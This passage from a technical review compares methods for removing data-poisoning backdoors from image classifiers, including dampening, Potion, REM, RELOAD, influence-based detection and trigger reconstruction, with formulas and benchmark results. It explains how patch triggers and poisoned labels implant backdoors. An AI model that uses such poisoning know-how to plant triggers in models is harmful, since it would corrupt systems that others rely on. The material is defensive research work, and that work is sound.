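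On this account, the number of poisoned images left matters more than the fraction found. Finding 80% of them leaves 200 if the attacker planted 1,000, but only 20 if the attacker planted 100. A developer who has inspected a random tenth of the data and found 50 poisoned images can estimate that about 450 remain. To get that number below 100 by inspection alone, they would have to check more than 80% of the dataset.

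Methods that train on the retain set, such as fine-tuning and SCRUB, also performed poorly against the patch until the forget set contained most of the poisoned samples. Bad Teacher did poorly too, which Goel and colleagues attribute to its random target outputs.

SCRUB did much better on PCam, a set of lymph-node scans classified by whether they contain cancerous tissue. SCRUB pushes the network away from the false label, which leaves only the true one when there are two classes. Retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher still needed most of the poisoned samples in the forget set.

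### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening was the exception in the benchmark. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the identified poisoned samples than to the rest of the data. Because it involves no further training, the network cannot relearn the backdoor from the undiscovered samples.

To measure how much a parameter θ_i matters to a set of samples S, the method calculates how strongly the loss on each sample reacts to a small change in that parameter, then squares and averages the results:

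F_i(S) = average of (∂ℓ(x, y; θ)/∂θ_i)² over the samples (x, y) in S

These averages approximate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's predicted probabilities are to its parameters. The diagonal has only one entry per parameter, whereas the full matrix has one for every pair of parameters and would be far too large to compute for a network with millions of parameters.

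The method then compares the parameter's importance to the forget set with its importance to the retain set:

r_i = F_i(D_f) / F_i(D_r)

Two settings determine what happens next. The threshold c decides which parameters to change, and the dampening constant d decides by how much:

- If r_i > c, multiply θ_i by d/r_i, or leave it unchanged if d/r_i is greater than 1.
- If r_i ≤ c, leave θ_i unchanged.

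Goel and colleagues found a few weights with ratios as high as about 800 in a backdoored network. Suppose a weight with a ratio of 800 is 0.4 and the threshold is 50. With a dampening constant of d = 50, the weight shrinks to 0.4 × 50/800 = 0.025, a sixteenth of its old value. The table compares it with two other weights of 0.4 under three of the dampening constants they would have tried with this threshold. Apart from the ratio of 800, the weights' values and ratios are invented.

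| Importance ratio | New value, d = 5 | New value, d = 50 | New value, d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With d = 5, a weight with a ratio of 60 loses more than 90% of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 40 loses nothing. A small error in estimating the ratio can therefore remove a weight that the network needs for ordinary images.

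The undiscovered poison in the retain set does little to make the patch's weights look important to ordinary data, because F_i(D_r) is an average over the whole set. If the developer has found 50 of 500 poisoned images, the remaining 450 make up 0.9% of the 49,950 retained images. A weight that matters only to stamped images would then have a ratio of about 1/0.009, or 111, which is still high enough to stand out. The ratio can be higher if less poison remains, or if the weight matters more to the identified images than to the others.

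With only 10% of the poison identified, this method restored corrected accuracy against the patch. It took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 8.94 points, from 90.52%, and on CIFAR-100 by 3.25 points, from 73.79%. These losses are averages over the fractions of poison identified, and they varied little with the fraction. In the same poisoning tests, each of the other methods raised accuracy on ordinary images by less than a point.

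The drop of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 is close to what the network would lose if it never predicted class 0. Dampening the weights that connect the patch to that class could have this side effect. On CIFAR-100, each class contributes at most one point, so losing one class cannot be the main cause of the drop.

The result also depends heavily on the settings. Goel and colleagues tried ten thresholds with five dampening constants each and kept the best of the 50 combinations for every data point. Some combinations removed the backdoor at every identified fraction, but only a few of those that kept ordinary accuracy highest removed it well.

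### Why dampening fails on swapped labels

In the same benchmark's test without a trigger, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cat images and half the dog images in CIFAR-10, then tested whether each method could restore the network's ability to tell cats from dogs. The results were the reverse of those with the trigger. Retraining improved steadily as the forget set grew, while dampening did not improve on the original model, regardless of the fraction of mislabeled images identified.

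Goel and colleagues suspected that a few weights hold most of a patch backdoor, whereas the confusion caused by swapping cat and dog labels is spread over many. They take the importance ratios as confirmation, because the patch produced a few extreme outliers, at around 800, while no ratio reached 200 with swapped labels.

The difference is in the predicted direction, but the amount of corruption may also contribute to it. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the patch affected 1% of the training images and the label swaps affected 10%. When more corrupted images remain in the retain set, the affected weights are more important to that set, so their ratios are lower. If the comparison used these tests, some of the gap between 800 and 200 may come from the amount of corruption rather than from how widely the network spreads it. Comparing ratios at equal amounts of corruption would separate the two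 effects.

Dampening is also likely to fail on swapped labels for a simpler reason. Almost no clean image contains the patch, so the network can classify clean images without the weights that detect it. But it uses the weights that distinguish cats from dogs on every correctly labelled cat and dog, and shrinking those weights cannot restore the distinction.

### How Potion measures importance

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) aimed to keep the benefit of dampening while reducing the loss of accuracy. They suspected that most of this loss came from inaccurate importance estimates, particularly those close to zero. If a weight's importance to the retain set is really 0.01 but the estimate is 0.0001, its ratio will be 100 times too high, and the method may shrink a weight that is important for ordinary images.

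Their importance measure uses neither the labels nor the loss. It takes the network's output for an image as a list of numbers f(x; θ), calculates the length of that list as a vector, ‖f(x; θ)‖, and asks how much the length changes with each parameter:

Ω_i(S) = average of |∂‖f(x; θ)‖/∂θ_i| over the images x in S

These values replace F_i in the ratio. Loss-Free, an earlier variant of dampening, used the squared length ‖f‖². The derivative of the squared length is 2‖f‖ times the derivative of the length, so images with large outputs count for more in the average. Using the length without squaring it avoids this extra weighting.

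The Fisher measure also exaggerates differences because it squares the derivatives. If a parameter's derivative is ten times as large on every identified image as on the retained ones, the Fisher ratio is 100, while the ratio using absolute values is 10. Because absolute values keep the importance values closer together, a poor estimate near zero is less likely to produce an extreme ratio.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup show on randomly generated outputs that squaring the length produces more extreme values. Their benchmark comparison is better evidence because it uses trained networks. Replacing the Loss-Free measure with theirs, while keeping the rest of the procedure, reduced the average accuracy loss from 2.62 to 1.41 points and slightly improved the repair.

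### Choosing the settings without clean data

An experimenter who knows every poisoned sample and its true label can try many settings and choose the one with the best corrected accuracy. A developer with only a partial list cannot do this, because they may not know the true labels of the stamped images, and any data they hold back for testing may contain the same poison as the training set.

Goel and colleagues proposed a score that a developer could compute by averaging accuracy on a validation set and the share of forget-set images whose predicted class changes after unlearning. A developer who used validation accuracy alone would tend to leave the backdoor in place, because the patch hardly affects validation accuracy.

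Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup point out that a perfect repair should not change every prediction. If the attacker chose the CIFAR-10 images at random, about a tenth already belonged to class 0, and a repaired model should still assign them to it. Yet a method scores better if it changes these predictions too, which it can only do by damaging the model.

Contaminated data also distort the accuracy half of the score. Suppose 450 of the 49,950 retained images are undiscovered poison and 405 of these have false labels. A backdoored model predicts the false labels, while a repaired one predicts the true classes, so the repair appears to lower accuracy on the retained images by 405/49,950, or 0.8 percentage points. The developer cannot distinguish this apparent loss from real damage. A validation set drawn from the same source would have the same problem.

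Potion therefore uses only the accuracy on the forget set, measured against the attacker's labels. This accuracy starts close to 100% and falls as the backdoor disappears. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate every parameter's importance to the training data and to the forget set.
2. Choose a high threshold, so that only the parameters with the most extreme ratios qualify, and dampen them with d = 1.
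3. Measure how often the model still gives the identified images the attacker's label.
4. If this accuracy is at least 20% of its original value, return to the original parameters, lower the threshold a little and dampen again. Otherwise stop.

The 20% limit allows for the 10% of images that really belong to class 0. In tests on CIFAR-10, the new importance measure gave good results over a wide range of limits. With limits below about 10%, the search began to damage the model because it had to change correct predictions to reach its target. With limits of 50% or more, it stopped before fully removing the backdoor. If the attacker had avoided images of the target class, as in the backdoor procedure described earlier, a repaired model could go well below 10% without this damage.

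The slow part of the calculation, measuring the importances, runs only once. On CIFAR-10 it took more than four seconds, and each later attempt took about 0.2 seconds. A complete run with 500 poisoned images averaged 11.3 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining on the same graphics card.

The stopping rule is useful even with the old importance measure. Combined with the original form of dampening, it reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 3.76 points and repaired the model better than the search over 50 combinations did. But it assumes that serious damage begins only after the backdoor has gone. The rule can't distinguish a repaired model from a ruined one, because both would stop giving the identified images the attacker's label.

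### What Potion achieves

The *Potion* experiments cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images and all ten identified fractions. *Potion* reports "poison healed", the corrected accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. The backdoored model scores 18.24% on this scale before unlearning, so the last column of the table gives the share of the remaining gap that each method closes, calculated as (score − 18.24)/(100 − 18.24).

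| Method | Poison healed | Change in clean accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 points | 92% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening, 50 settings | 83.41% | −5.68 points | 80% |
| Retraining without the forget set | 40.68% | +0.04 points | 27% |
| Untouched model | 18.24% | 0 | 0% |

The corrected accuracy of 18.24% without any repair overstates how often the network resists the patch, because the benchmark counts images from class 0, the backdoor's target. A backdoor that sent every stamped image to class 0 would still score about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The rest of the 18.24% probably comes from settings where the backdoor was weaker, such as those with only 100 poisoned images.

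The average for retraining also suggests that the amount of poison matters. If retraining had never helped at identified fractions up to 80% and had worked perfectly at 90% and 100%, it would have averaged 34.6%. The reported average is six points higher, so retraining must have helped at 80% or below in some settings, most likely those with 100 poisoned images, where finding 60% leaves only 40. The large standard deviation of 32 points is consistent with retraining failing in most settings and succeeding completely in a few.

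These studies do not report the attack success rate (ASR), but corrected accuracy limits how high it can be. If Potion's average applied to the CIFAR-10 network, about 85% of all stamped images would get their true class. Even if every error went to class 0, the ASR, excluding images that belong to class 0, would be at most about 17%. Many of the errors must be ordinary ones, since the network also gets nearly 10% of clean images wrong. If those errors stayed the same, the ASR would be about 7% or less. This is a rough estimate based on an average over two datasets.

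Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup also tested the extreme case where the developer has found only one poisoned image. Potion scored 68.01% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.34 points, while the original form of dampening had no effect. Potion's score had a standard deviation of 14.61 points across settings.

When the forget set contains a single image, its accuracy is 100% until the model stops giving that image the attacker's label, then drops to 0%. The stopping rule then ends the search, even if the patch still works on many other images. Larger steps help because they tend to overshoot that point. Multiplying the search's control variable by 2 at each step instead of 1.1 raised the score to 80.64%, while multiplying it by 1.01 lowered the score to 50.07%. The larger steps also raised the main average from 93.72% to 95.64%, but the loss grew from 1.41 to 1.83 points. The method can therefore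 achieve a higher average than the published one, although a developer would not know in advance which step size gives the best repair.

Potion's settings carried over to a vision transformer. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on poisoned versions of Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, and of ImageNet itself. These averages cover the same ten identified fractions:

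| Dataset and trigger | Potion | Retraining | Untouched model | Clean accuracy lost by Potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, white patch | 97.28% | 25.82% | 12.64% | 0.51 points |
| Imagenette, patch in a random corner | 97.67% | 65.43% | 56.33% | 1.55 points |
| Imagenette, faint waves over the whole image | 80.78% | 26.15% | 14.25% | 2.13 points |
| ImageNet, white patch | 70.83% | 39.80% | 11.02% | 0.36 points |

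The wave pattern was the hardest of the Imagenette triggers to remove. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup suggest that a separate patch is easier to isolate in the network than a pattern blended with the whole image. The moving patch's backdoor could still be removed, although it was already weak, with an attack success rate of 56.33% before unlearning. Unlearning had no effect when the forget set contained one image with a moving patch, perhaps because one image shows the patch in only one of its four positions.

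The lower result on ImageNet suggests that the 93.72% figure may not hold for larger datasets. At most 1,000 of ImageNet's more than a million training images were poisoned, and both the repair and the strength of the backdoor varied widely between settings.

### Redirecting the poison

Potion avoids training on the contaminated retain set. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues use that set in their method, REM, but try to keep whatever it teaches about the patch in a separate part of the network, which they later discard. The method has four steps:

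1. Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
2. Remove the known poison from the original part, using only the forget set. This step uses Negative Preference Optimization, a relative of gradient ascent that is less prone to wrecking the model, and stops when fewer than 20% of the identified images still get the attacker's label.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the known poison with its false labels, while continuing to remove the known poison from the original part.
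4. Discard the new neurons.

In step 3, every image passes through the whole original network but only a fixed selection of the new neurons. Most images get their own random 20% of the new neurons, while all the identified poisoned images share one selection. Each of these poisoned images trains the shared neurons to associate the patch with class 0, so the network can most easily store that association there.

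The method does not identify the other poisoned images, but the random selections overlap. An undiscovered stamped image passes through an average of 20% of the shared neurons, which already respond to the patch. Training can then fit the image's false label without restoring the rule in the original part. Training on clean images also repairs the ordinary accuracy that step 2 damaged.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues implanted a patch backdoor in a ResNet-9 and identified half of the poisoned images. Before unlearning, the network assigned the attacker's label to 99.0% of the poisoned images. After five unlearning passes, the original part of the network did so for about 10%, while the enlarged network with the shared neurons switched on still gave the attacker's label. They describe 10% as chance for ten classes. A correct classifier would also score 10% if a tenth of the poisoned images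 already belonged to class 0, the attacker's class, so the figure alone does not show that the remaining network is classifying at random.

The main comparison covers three kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10, each affecting 1,000 images: random false labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a patch. The networks have half the usual capacity, and the results are averaged over the three kinds of corruption and ten values for the fraction of corrupted images identified. "Healed" here is the plain percentage of corrupted training images that the model assigns to their true class, and the combined score is this percentage multiplied by clean accuracy.

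| Method | Healed | Clean accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.98% | 86.97% | 55.50 |
| Retraining | 53.61% | 90.46% | 48.52 |
| SCRUB | 47.09% | 90.71% | 42.69 |
| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% | 36.16 |
| Untouched model | 35.33% | 89.94% | 31.72 |

Potion comes near the bottom of the table because it fails on corruption without a shared pattern. When no small group of weights holds the false labels, Potion keeps dampening more of the network until accuracy on the forget set falls, and by then the model is ruined. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, whose first author also led the work on Potion, still describe it as excellent against the patch. The table measures how well a method copes with different kinds of corruption, so it doesn't show that REM removes a patch better.

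Gradient ascent, which Goel and colleagues left out of their comparison, did better than its reputation suggests. Like dampening, it does not train on the retain set, so the poisoned samples left in that set cannot restore the backdoor. It performed best on the patch and worse on less regular corruption, which fits the earlier argument that one change can undo a rule shared across many images.

REM's advantage depends on the network and the amount of corruption. With a CIFAR-10 network at full capacity, its combined score falls from 73.40 to 59.65, but it still beats the other methods. On Imagenette with only 100 corrupted images, it scores 60.98, compared with 54.52 for SCRUB and 51.49 for retraining. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to there being fewer corrupted images, which reintroduce less of the fault during training.

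### Unlearning without keeping the forget set

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a privacy problem with most unlearning methods. They need the data that a person has asked a company to delete, so the company has to keep that data until the unlearning is complete. The paper's method, RELOAD, needs only the retain set and a gradient saved at the end of the original training.

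The saved gradient g_D is the sum of the loss gradients over all training images. Subtracting g_r, the same sum over the retain set, leaves the sum over the forget set:

g_f = g_D − g_r

RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step with g_f. It then divides the size of g_f by the size of g_D for each parameter, adding a small constant to both to avoid division by zero. It resets the parameters with the lowest ratios to random values and fine-tunes the network on the retain set until training converges.

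This selection is almost the reverse of dampening, which targets parameters with a high ratio. Newatia and colleagues reason that a small gradient on the forget set means the parameter already fits those samples well and therefore holds information about them. Dampening squares each sample's gradient before averaging, so that opposing gradients cannot cancel, and a high value indicates that the parameter is important.

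RELOAD, described as "forget set-free" in its paper's title, does not need copies of the poisoned images, but someone has to know which images to leave out of the retain set. In the corrective benchmark, the retain set still contains all the undetected poisoned images.

For CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, Newatia and colleagues report high corrected accuracy at every identified fraction, including 10%. The 10% result is surprising because the method ends by fine-tuning on a retain set that still contains 90 stamped images with the attacker's label, which should bring the backdoor back if Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues are right. Resetting selected weights may make the backdoor harder to relearn. But 100 is also the smallest number of poisoned images in the benchmark, so this result does not show that the method would work with 450 or 900 left in the retain set.

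On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher outperformed RELOAD against the poison but required much more computation. This conflicts with the benchmark's original results, where Bad Teacher did poorly on both datasets, so the implementations or settings may differ in a way that affects the comparison. Newatia and colleagues took their baselines for this task from Goel and colleagues. These baselines include the original form of dampening but not Potion or REM.

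Potion therefore still has the strongest result for a patch backdoor on the original benchmark across both datasets and all three amounts of poison, with 93.72% healed at the standard step size and 95.64% at the larger one. REM is better supported when the developer has found corrupted samples but cannot tell whether they share a pattern. RELOAD's result at 100 poisoned images could change this ranking only after a direct comparison with both methods at 500 and 1,000.

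## Unlearning without a list of the poisoned samples

Potion can start from a single poisoned image, but a developer who suspects a backdoor may have none. They can still search the training data for poisoned samples, reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, or adjust the model using only images they trust. A search requires the training data, which someone who downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have. Reconstruction and adjustment need only the model and, typically, a few hundred to a few thousand clean images.

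### Isolating samples by their early loss

Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defence by Li, Koren and colleagues, relies on the loss on poisoned images falling quickly when augmentation is off. But many clean images soon have a low loss too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10%, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned.

For the first 20 passes, the method therefore replaces the usual loss with

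average of sign(ℓ(x, y; θ) − γ) × ℓ(x, y; θ), with γ = 0.5

Training lowers the loss on an image as usual when it is above 0.5, but flips the sign and raises the loss when it is below 0.5. Most clean images therefore stay near 0.5, where the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. The loss on stamped images falls too fast for the sign flip to hold it back. With this modified loss, all of the 500 lowest-loss images were poisoned.

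The network then trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 passes, which restores its clean accuracy. In the last 20 passes, at a much lower learning rate, training minimises

(average loss on the other 49,500 images) − (average loss on the 500 isolated images)

The second term is gradient ascent. Because both terms are averages, the 500 isolated images together have as much weight as all the others. At a poison rate of 10%, the other images include 4,500 poisoned samples, which make up only 9% of that group. If every stamped image contributes an equally large gradient, the total gradient away from the false label is about eleven times as strong as the total towards it. At a poison rate of 50%, it is still twice as strong.

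This would explain why the method needs so few poisoned samples. At a 10% poison rate, it lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 3.04%, and clean accuracy rose from 85.43% to 86.11%. At a 50% poison rate, the attack success rate fell to 4.98%, although the isolated images were only 2% of the poisoned ones. Li, Koren and colleagues also tried discarding the same 500 images and retraining, fine-tuning without them, and relabeling them. At a 10% poison rate, each of these left the attack success rate at or just below 100%.

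The developer has to control training from the start and turn augmentation off while isolating the samples, because random crops can slow the learning of a corner patch. A false alarm does little harm to accuracy, however. On a dataset without poison, the method isolated and unlearned 500 harmless images, and clean accuracy was 88.41% instead of 89.12%.

### Tracing one misclassified image to its source

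Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a trained model and one test image that the trigger has caused it to misclassify. A user might report such an image, or a team testing the model might come across it. The method then estimates which training images are responsible, using influence functions. For a test image z′ with the label that the model gave it, the influence of a training image z is

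influence = ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which the method approximates. A positive value means that giving z more weight in training would make the model more confident in its answer. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, but the detection rule only makes sense without it.)

On its own, this score is a poor detector, so the method looks at how it changes:

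1. Make several copies of the misclassified image. Give each a random label and a random alteration, such as a rotation, a blur or a change of colour.
2. For every training image, subtract its influence on the original from its influence on each copy.
3. Flag the training image if the difference is below a threshold for all the copies, or for all but one or two.

Suppose the model classifies a stamped test image of a horse as an aeroplane. A stamped training image of a ship, labelled "aeroplane", strongly supports that prediction. Once the horse's label changes to "truck", the ship is evidence against the label, and its influence drops sharply. The influence of most clean images changes little, or rises for at least some of the copies.

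Li, Li and colleagues compared six detectors on a 3×3 checkerboard patch in the bottom right corner of each poisoned image, using a ResNet-18. They poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 350 in CIFAR-100. The numbers of clean images in the table can be calculated from the two preceding columns.

| Detector | Poison found, CIFAR-10 | Share of flagged images that are poisoned | Clean images flagged, roughly | Poison found, CIFAR-100 | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
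|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-Influence | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,300 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| EK-FAC (plain influence) | 67.1% | 2.8% | 12,000 | 70.0% | 3.2% |
| TRAK (plain influence) | 93.6% | 1.9% | 24,000 | 100% | 1.4% |
| Activation clustering | 94.9% | 2.2% | 21,000 | 96.3% | 1.6% |
| Spectral signatures | 88.3% | 3.6% | 12,000 | 82.6% | 1.3% |
| Frequency analysis | 72.3% | 8.0% | 4,200 | 85.7% | 5.3% |

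After retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged, the attack success rate was below 5% on both datasets, and clean accuracy hardly fell. The method missed four or five poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and about eleven on CIFAR-100, too few to implant the backdoor again. Its false positives did little harm because removing 2,300 images takes away less than 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. TRAK finds nearly as many of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, but the developer would have to discard half the data.

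In a test on Imagenette with a larger patch of 22×22 pixels, false positives lowered clean accuracy. Retraining based on either list removed the backdoor, with attack success rates of 0.3% for EK-FAC and 0.8% for Δ-Influence, but clean accuracy was 68.7% with EK-FAC's list and 79.7% with Δ-Influence's. Starting from five misclassified images instead of one raised the poisoned share of the Δ-Influence list from 49.0% to 66.7%.

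False positives do more damage if the developer uses gradient ascent, which trains the network away from the correct labels of these clean samples. When Li, Li and colleagues used SCRUB on the lists from EK-FAC, activation clustering and spectral signatures, the networks ended up no better than untrained ones. On the much cleaner Δ-Influence lists, SCRUB and Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the poison but lowered clean accuracy, and Bad Teacher left the backdoor in place.

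Fine-tuning on the unflagged images worked about as well as retraining. This is hard to reconcile with a test in which Li, Koren and colleagues isolated 20% of the data. Retraining on the rest gave an attack success rate of 11.21%, so the isolated images must have included nearly all the poisoned ones, but fine-tuning all layers left the rate at 99.12%. The learning rate and number of passes probably matter a lot, so a developer should not assume that fine-tuning has worked.

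### How errors in the list affect the repair

*Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, compares nine methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Its trigger is an 8×8-pixel patch at 20% opacity, which is larger and fainter than a white 3×3 square. Four of the methods use a list of suspected samples, which comes from a simulated detector whose errors can be controlled. The list is always as long as the true list, with clean images in place of any poisoned samples it misses. At a poison rate of 1% and an identified fraction of 80%, for example, it has 400 poisoned images and 100 clean ones.

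"Remove and retrain" discards the listed images and trains the model again on the rest. "Poisoned sample sensitivity" alternates gradient ascent on the listed images with ordinary training on the others. The thesis's version of Anti-Backdoor Learning fine-tunes the model on the unlisted images, then applies gradient ascent to the listed ones. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent. Before unlearning, the attack success rate was 99.5% and clean accuracy was 88.7% at a poison rate of 1%. At a poison rate of 10%, they were 96.4% and 86.7%.

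| Method | Poison rate | 100% identified | 80% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and retrain | 1% | 8.4 / 82.9 | 66.7 / 82.0 | 95.4 / 84.6 | 98.7 / 84.3 |
| Remove and retrain | 10% | 2.1 / 83.0 | 38.1 / 83.7 | 78.1 / 81.3 | 94.2 / 79.5 |
| Poisoned sample sensitivity | 1% | 7.1 / 88.9 | 94.5 / 88.7 | 98.6 / 88.6 | 95.6 / 88.5 |
| Poisoned sample sensitivity | 10% | 1.0 / 84.2 | 92.5 / 84.4 | 93.8 / 85.0 | 94.1 / 87.1 |
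| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 1% | 2.9 / 90.9 | 87.2 / 91.4 | 89.3 / 91.0 | 98.1 / 91.3 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 10% | 1.0 / 91.0 | 1.0 / 90.0 | 2.0 / 90.0 | 98.0 / 91.0 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 1% | 25.9 / 86.7 | 61.1 / 88.0 | 99.9 / 88.4 | 99.6 / 88.7 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 10% | 7.5 / 85.0 | 3.5 / 86.8 | 4.1 / 86.7 | 4.1 / 86.7 |

At a poison rate of 1%, every method fails once a fifth of the list is wrong. At 10%, Anti-Backdoor Learning still works when half the list is wrong. When 20% of the poisoned samples are identified at this higher rate, the patch's attack success rate stays at 98%. Aramandla concludes that the method works in this case, but that is true only of some other triggers in the thesis.

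The isolation experiments succeeded with lists that held only 10% of the poisoned samples but no clean images, while the 20% list in the thesis is four-fifths clean. This suggests that a short, accurate list is better than a long one with many errors. The thesis can't confirm this, because each sample its lists miss also adds a false positive. It also doesn't explain why a list that is 80% correct fails at 1%. Aramandla found that the ascent needs more passes when the list is less accurate, and that too many passes damage the model, so the choice of stopping point may explain some of these results.

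Some methods in the thesis, including remove and retrain, also stop early once the attack success rate is low enough. A real defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do that.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender without the training data can search for the trigger in the model itself. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues do this by treating the mask m and the pattern p in the stamping formula as unknowns. The defender takes a set of clean images and, for each class t in turn, looks for the m and p that minimise

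average of ℓ((1 − m)·x + m·p, t; θ) + λ × (sum of the entries of m)

The first term is small when the pattern makes the model classify the images as class t, whatever they show. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the mask small. The pattern usually has to cover much of the image to make the model classify ships, cats and horses as aeroplanes, but a few pixels are enough if aeroplane is the target class of a patch backdoor. If one class needs a far smaller mask than the others, it is probably the target, and its pattern is an estimate of the trigger.

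A 3×3 patch suits this search because its mask adds up to 9, out of a possible 1,024 on a CIFAR-10 image. A pattern blended over the whole image at 20% opacity adds up to about 205, which may be no smaller than the mask needed to move images into a class with no backdoor. The search can also miss an all-to-all backdoor, which has no single target class, or find a natural bias instead of a trigger, as happened with the pattern that made CLIP predict "television".

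To unlearn the backdoor, the defender stamps the recovered pattern on clean images, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes the model on them. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this trains the network on images that contain the patch, and a stamped ship labelled "ship" contradicts the learned rule that the patch indicates the attacker's target class.

Li, Koren and colleagues combined the Neural Cleanse search with gradient ascent. Using 500 clean images, they reduced the attack success rate for a patch trigger from 100% to 0.12%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.43% to 85.38%. Ordinary errors at this accuracy should produce an attack success rate of roughly 1.6%, so the ascent may have overshot.

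### Generating many candidate triggers

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, present BAERASER, which trains small generator networks to produce a range of possible triggers instead of a single one. A generator G turns random noise δ into a pattern. For each class t and each of several thresholds ε between 0 and 1, the method minimises

average of max(0, ε − p_t(x + G(δ))) − η × (variety of the patterns)

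The first term reaches zero once the pattern gives class t a probability of at least ε. The second term, weighted by η, rewards the generator for producing different patterns from different noise. The method then keeps only patterns that work on a whole batch of images, to exclude those that happen to change the model's prediction on just one.

To unlearn the patterns that remain, it minimises

α × [ℓ(clean images, true labels) − ℓ(images with a recovered trigger, target class)] + β × Σ ω_k |θ_k − θ₀,k|

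Here θ₀ is the backdoored model's parameters, and ω_k is the size of the clean loss's gradient with respect to parameter k. The penalty discourages changes to a parameter more strongly when the clean loss is more sensitive to it, whereas Hoang's penalty weights all parameters equally.

On CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch, BAERASER lowered the attack success rate from 98.80% to 7.96% and reduced clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Fine-tuning with generated triggers lowered the attack success rate almost as much, to 9.52%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, with 2.20% for BAERASER and 20.19% for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues gave every defence clean images from the test set, then measured the results on the same set. They don't mention removing those images before testing, so the figures may be slightly too favourable.

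Liu and colleagues argue that BAERASER works better on larger patches because these form more distinctive features. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this, with an attack success rate of 4.66% after unlearning a 7×7 patch. On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, though, the 3×3 patch gave the lowest rate. A 3×3 patch leaves little to reconstruct, since its nine pixels hold only 27 colour values. The recovered triggers shown in the paper are also 3×3, but it doesn't explain how a defender would know the size. Position seems to matter less, since the generated patches often appeared in a different place from the attacker's and the unlearning still worked.

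BAERASER did less well in an independent test by Hsieh and colleagues, who gave it the true trigger so that only its unlearning step could fail. On a white patch, it scored 59.5 on their measure of forgetting and remaining accuracy. A fine-tuning method that penalises differences between the network's activations on clean and stamped images scored 94.62. Across the six patches, BAERASER's scores ranged from 36.99 to 89.6.

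### Using clean images only

The simplest remaining option is to fine-tune the model on trusted images, which has the weakness already described. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, on the assumption that some of them respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes what is left. After fine-pruning, the attack success rate of a CIFAR-10 patch backdoor was 32.07% in experiments by Liu and colleagues but 99.98% in those by Li, Koren and colleagues.

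Adversarial neuron pruning disturbs a model's neurons slightly, measures how much this harms its predictions on clean images, and removes the most sensitive neurons. The idea is that a small disturbance to a backdoor neuron can make the model predict the target class even without a patch.

Neural attention distillation first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original model is the student. At several layers, the method adds up the strength of the activations at each position in the image to make an attention map. It then trains the student to match both the teacher's maps and the true labels, which should reduce the student's attention to the patch. In tests by Liu and colleagues with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell to 4.24%, but clean accuracy dropped from 83.81% to 69.00%. Li, Koren and colleagues obtained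 a similar attack success rate, 3.56%, and lost only about three points of clean accuracy.

Adversarial Unlearning via Implicit Hypergradient (I-BAU), which Zeng, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines a search for a trigger with a repair. Its objective has two levels:

minimise over θ: [maximise over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C: (1/n) × Σ ℓ(x_i + δ, y_i; θ)]

The inner level looks for the single pattern δ, of Euclidean length at most C, that does the most harm when added to all n clean images. The outer level changes the parameters so that the model gives the true labels despite that pattern. The method alternates between the two, searching again after each repair, and doesn't need to identify the target class. C has to be large enough for the search to find something like the real trigger. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, adding a white 3×3 patch to a black corner changes 27 values by 1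 each, so the change has length √27, or about 5.2.

The worst pattern depends on the parameters, so changing θ affects the loss in two ways. If h(δ, θ) is the average loss and δ*(θ) is the worst pattern, the gradient for the outer level is

∂h/∂θ + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂h/∂δ

The whole expression is the hypergradient. The method calculates dδ*/dθ from second derivatives at the worst pattern, without backpropagating through every step of the inner search.

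The thesis also reports results for these methods on its 8×8 patch with different numbers of clean images. Each cell gives the attack success rate and clean accuracy after unlearning.

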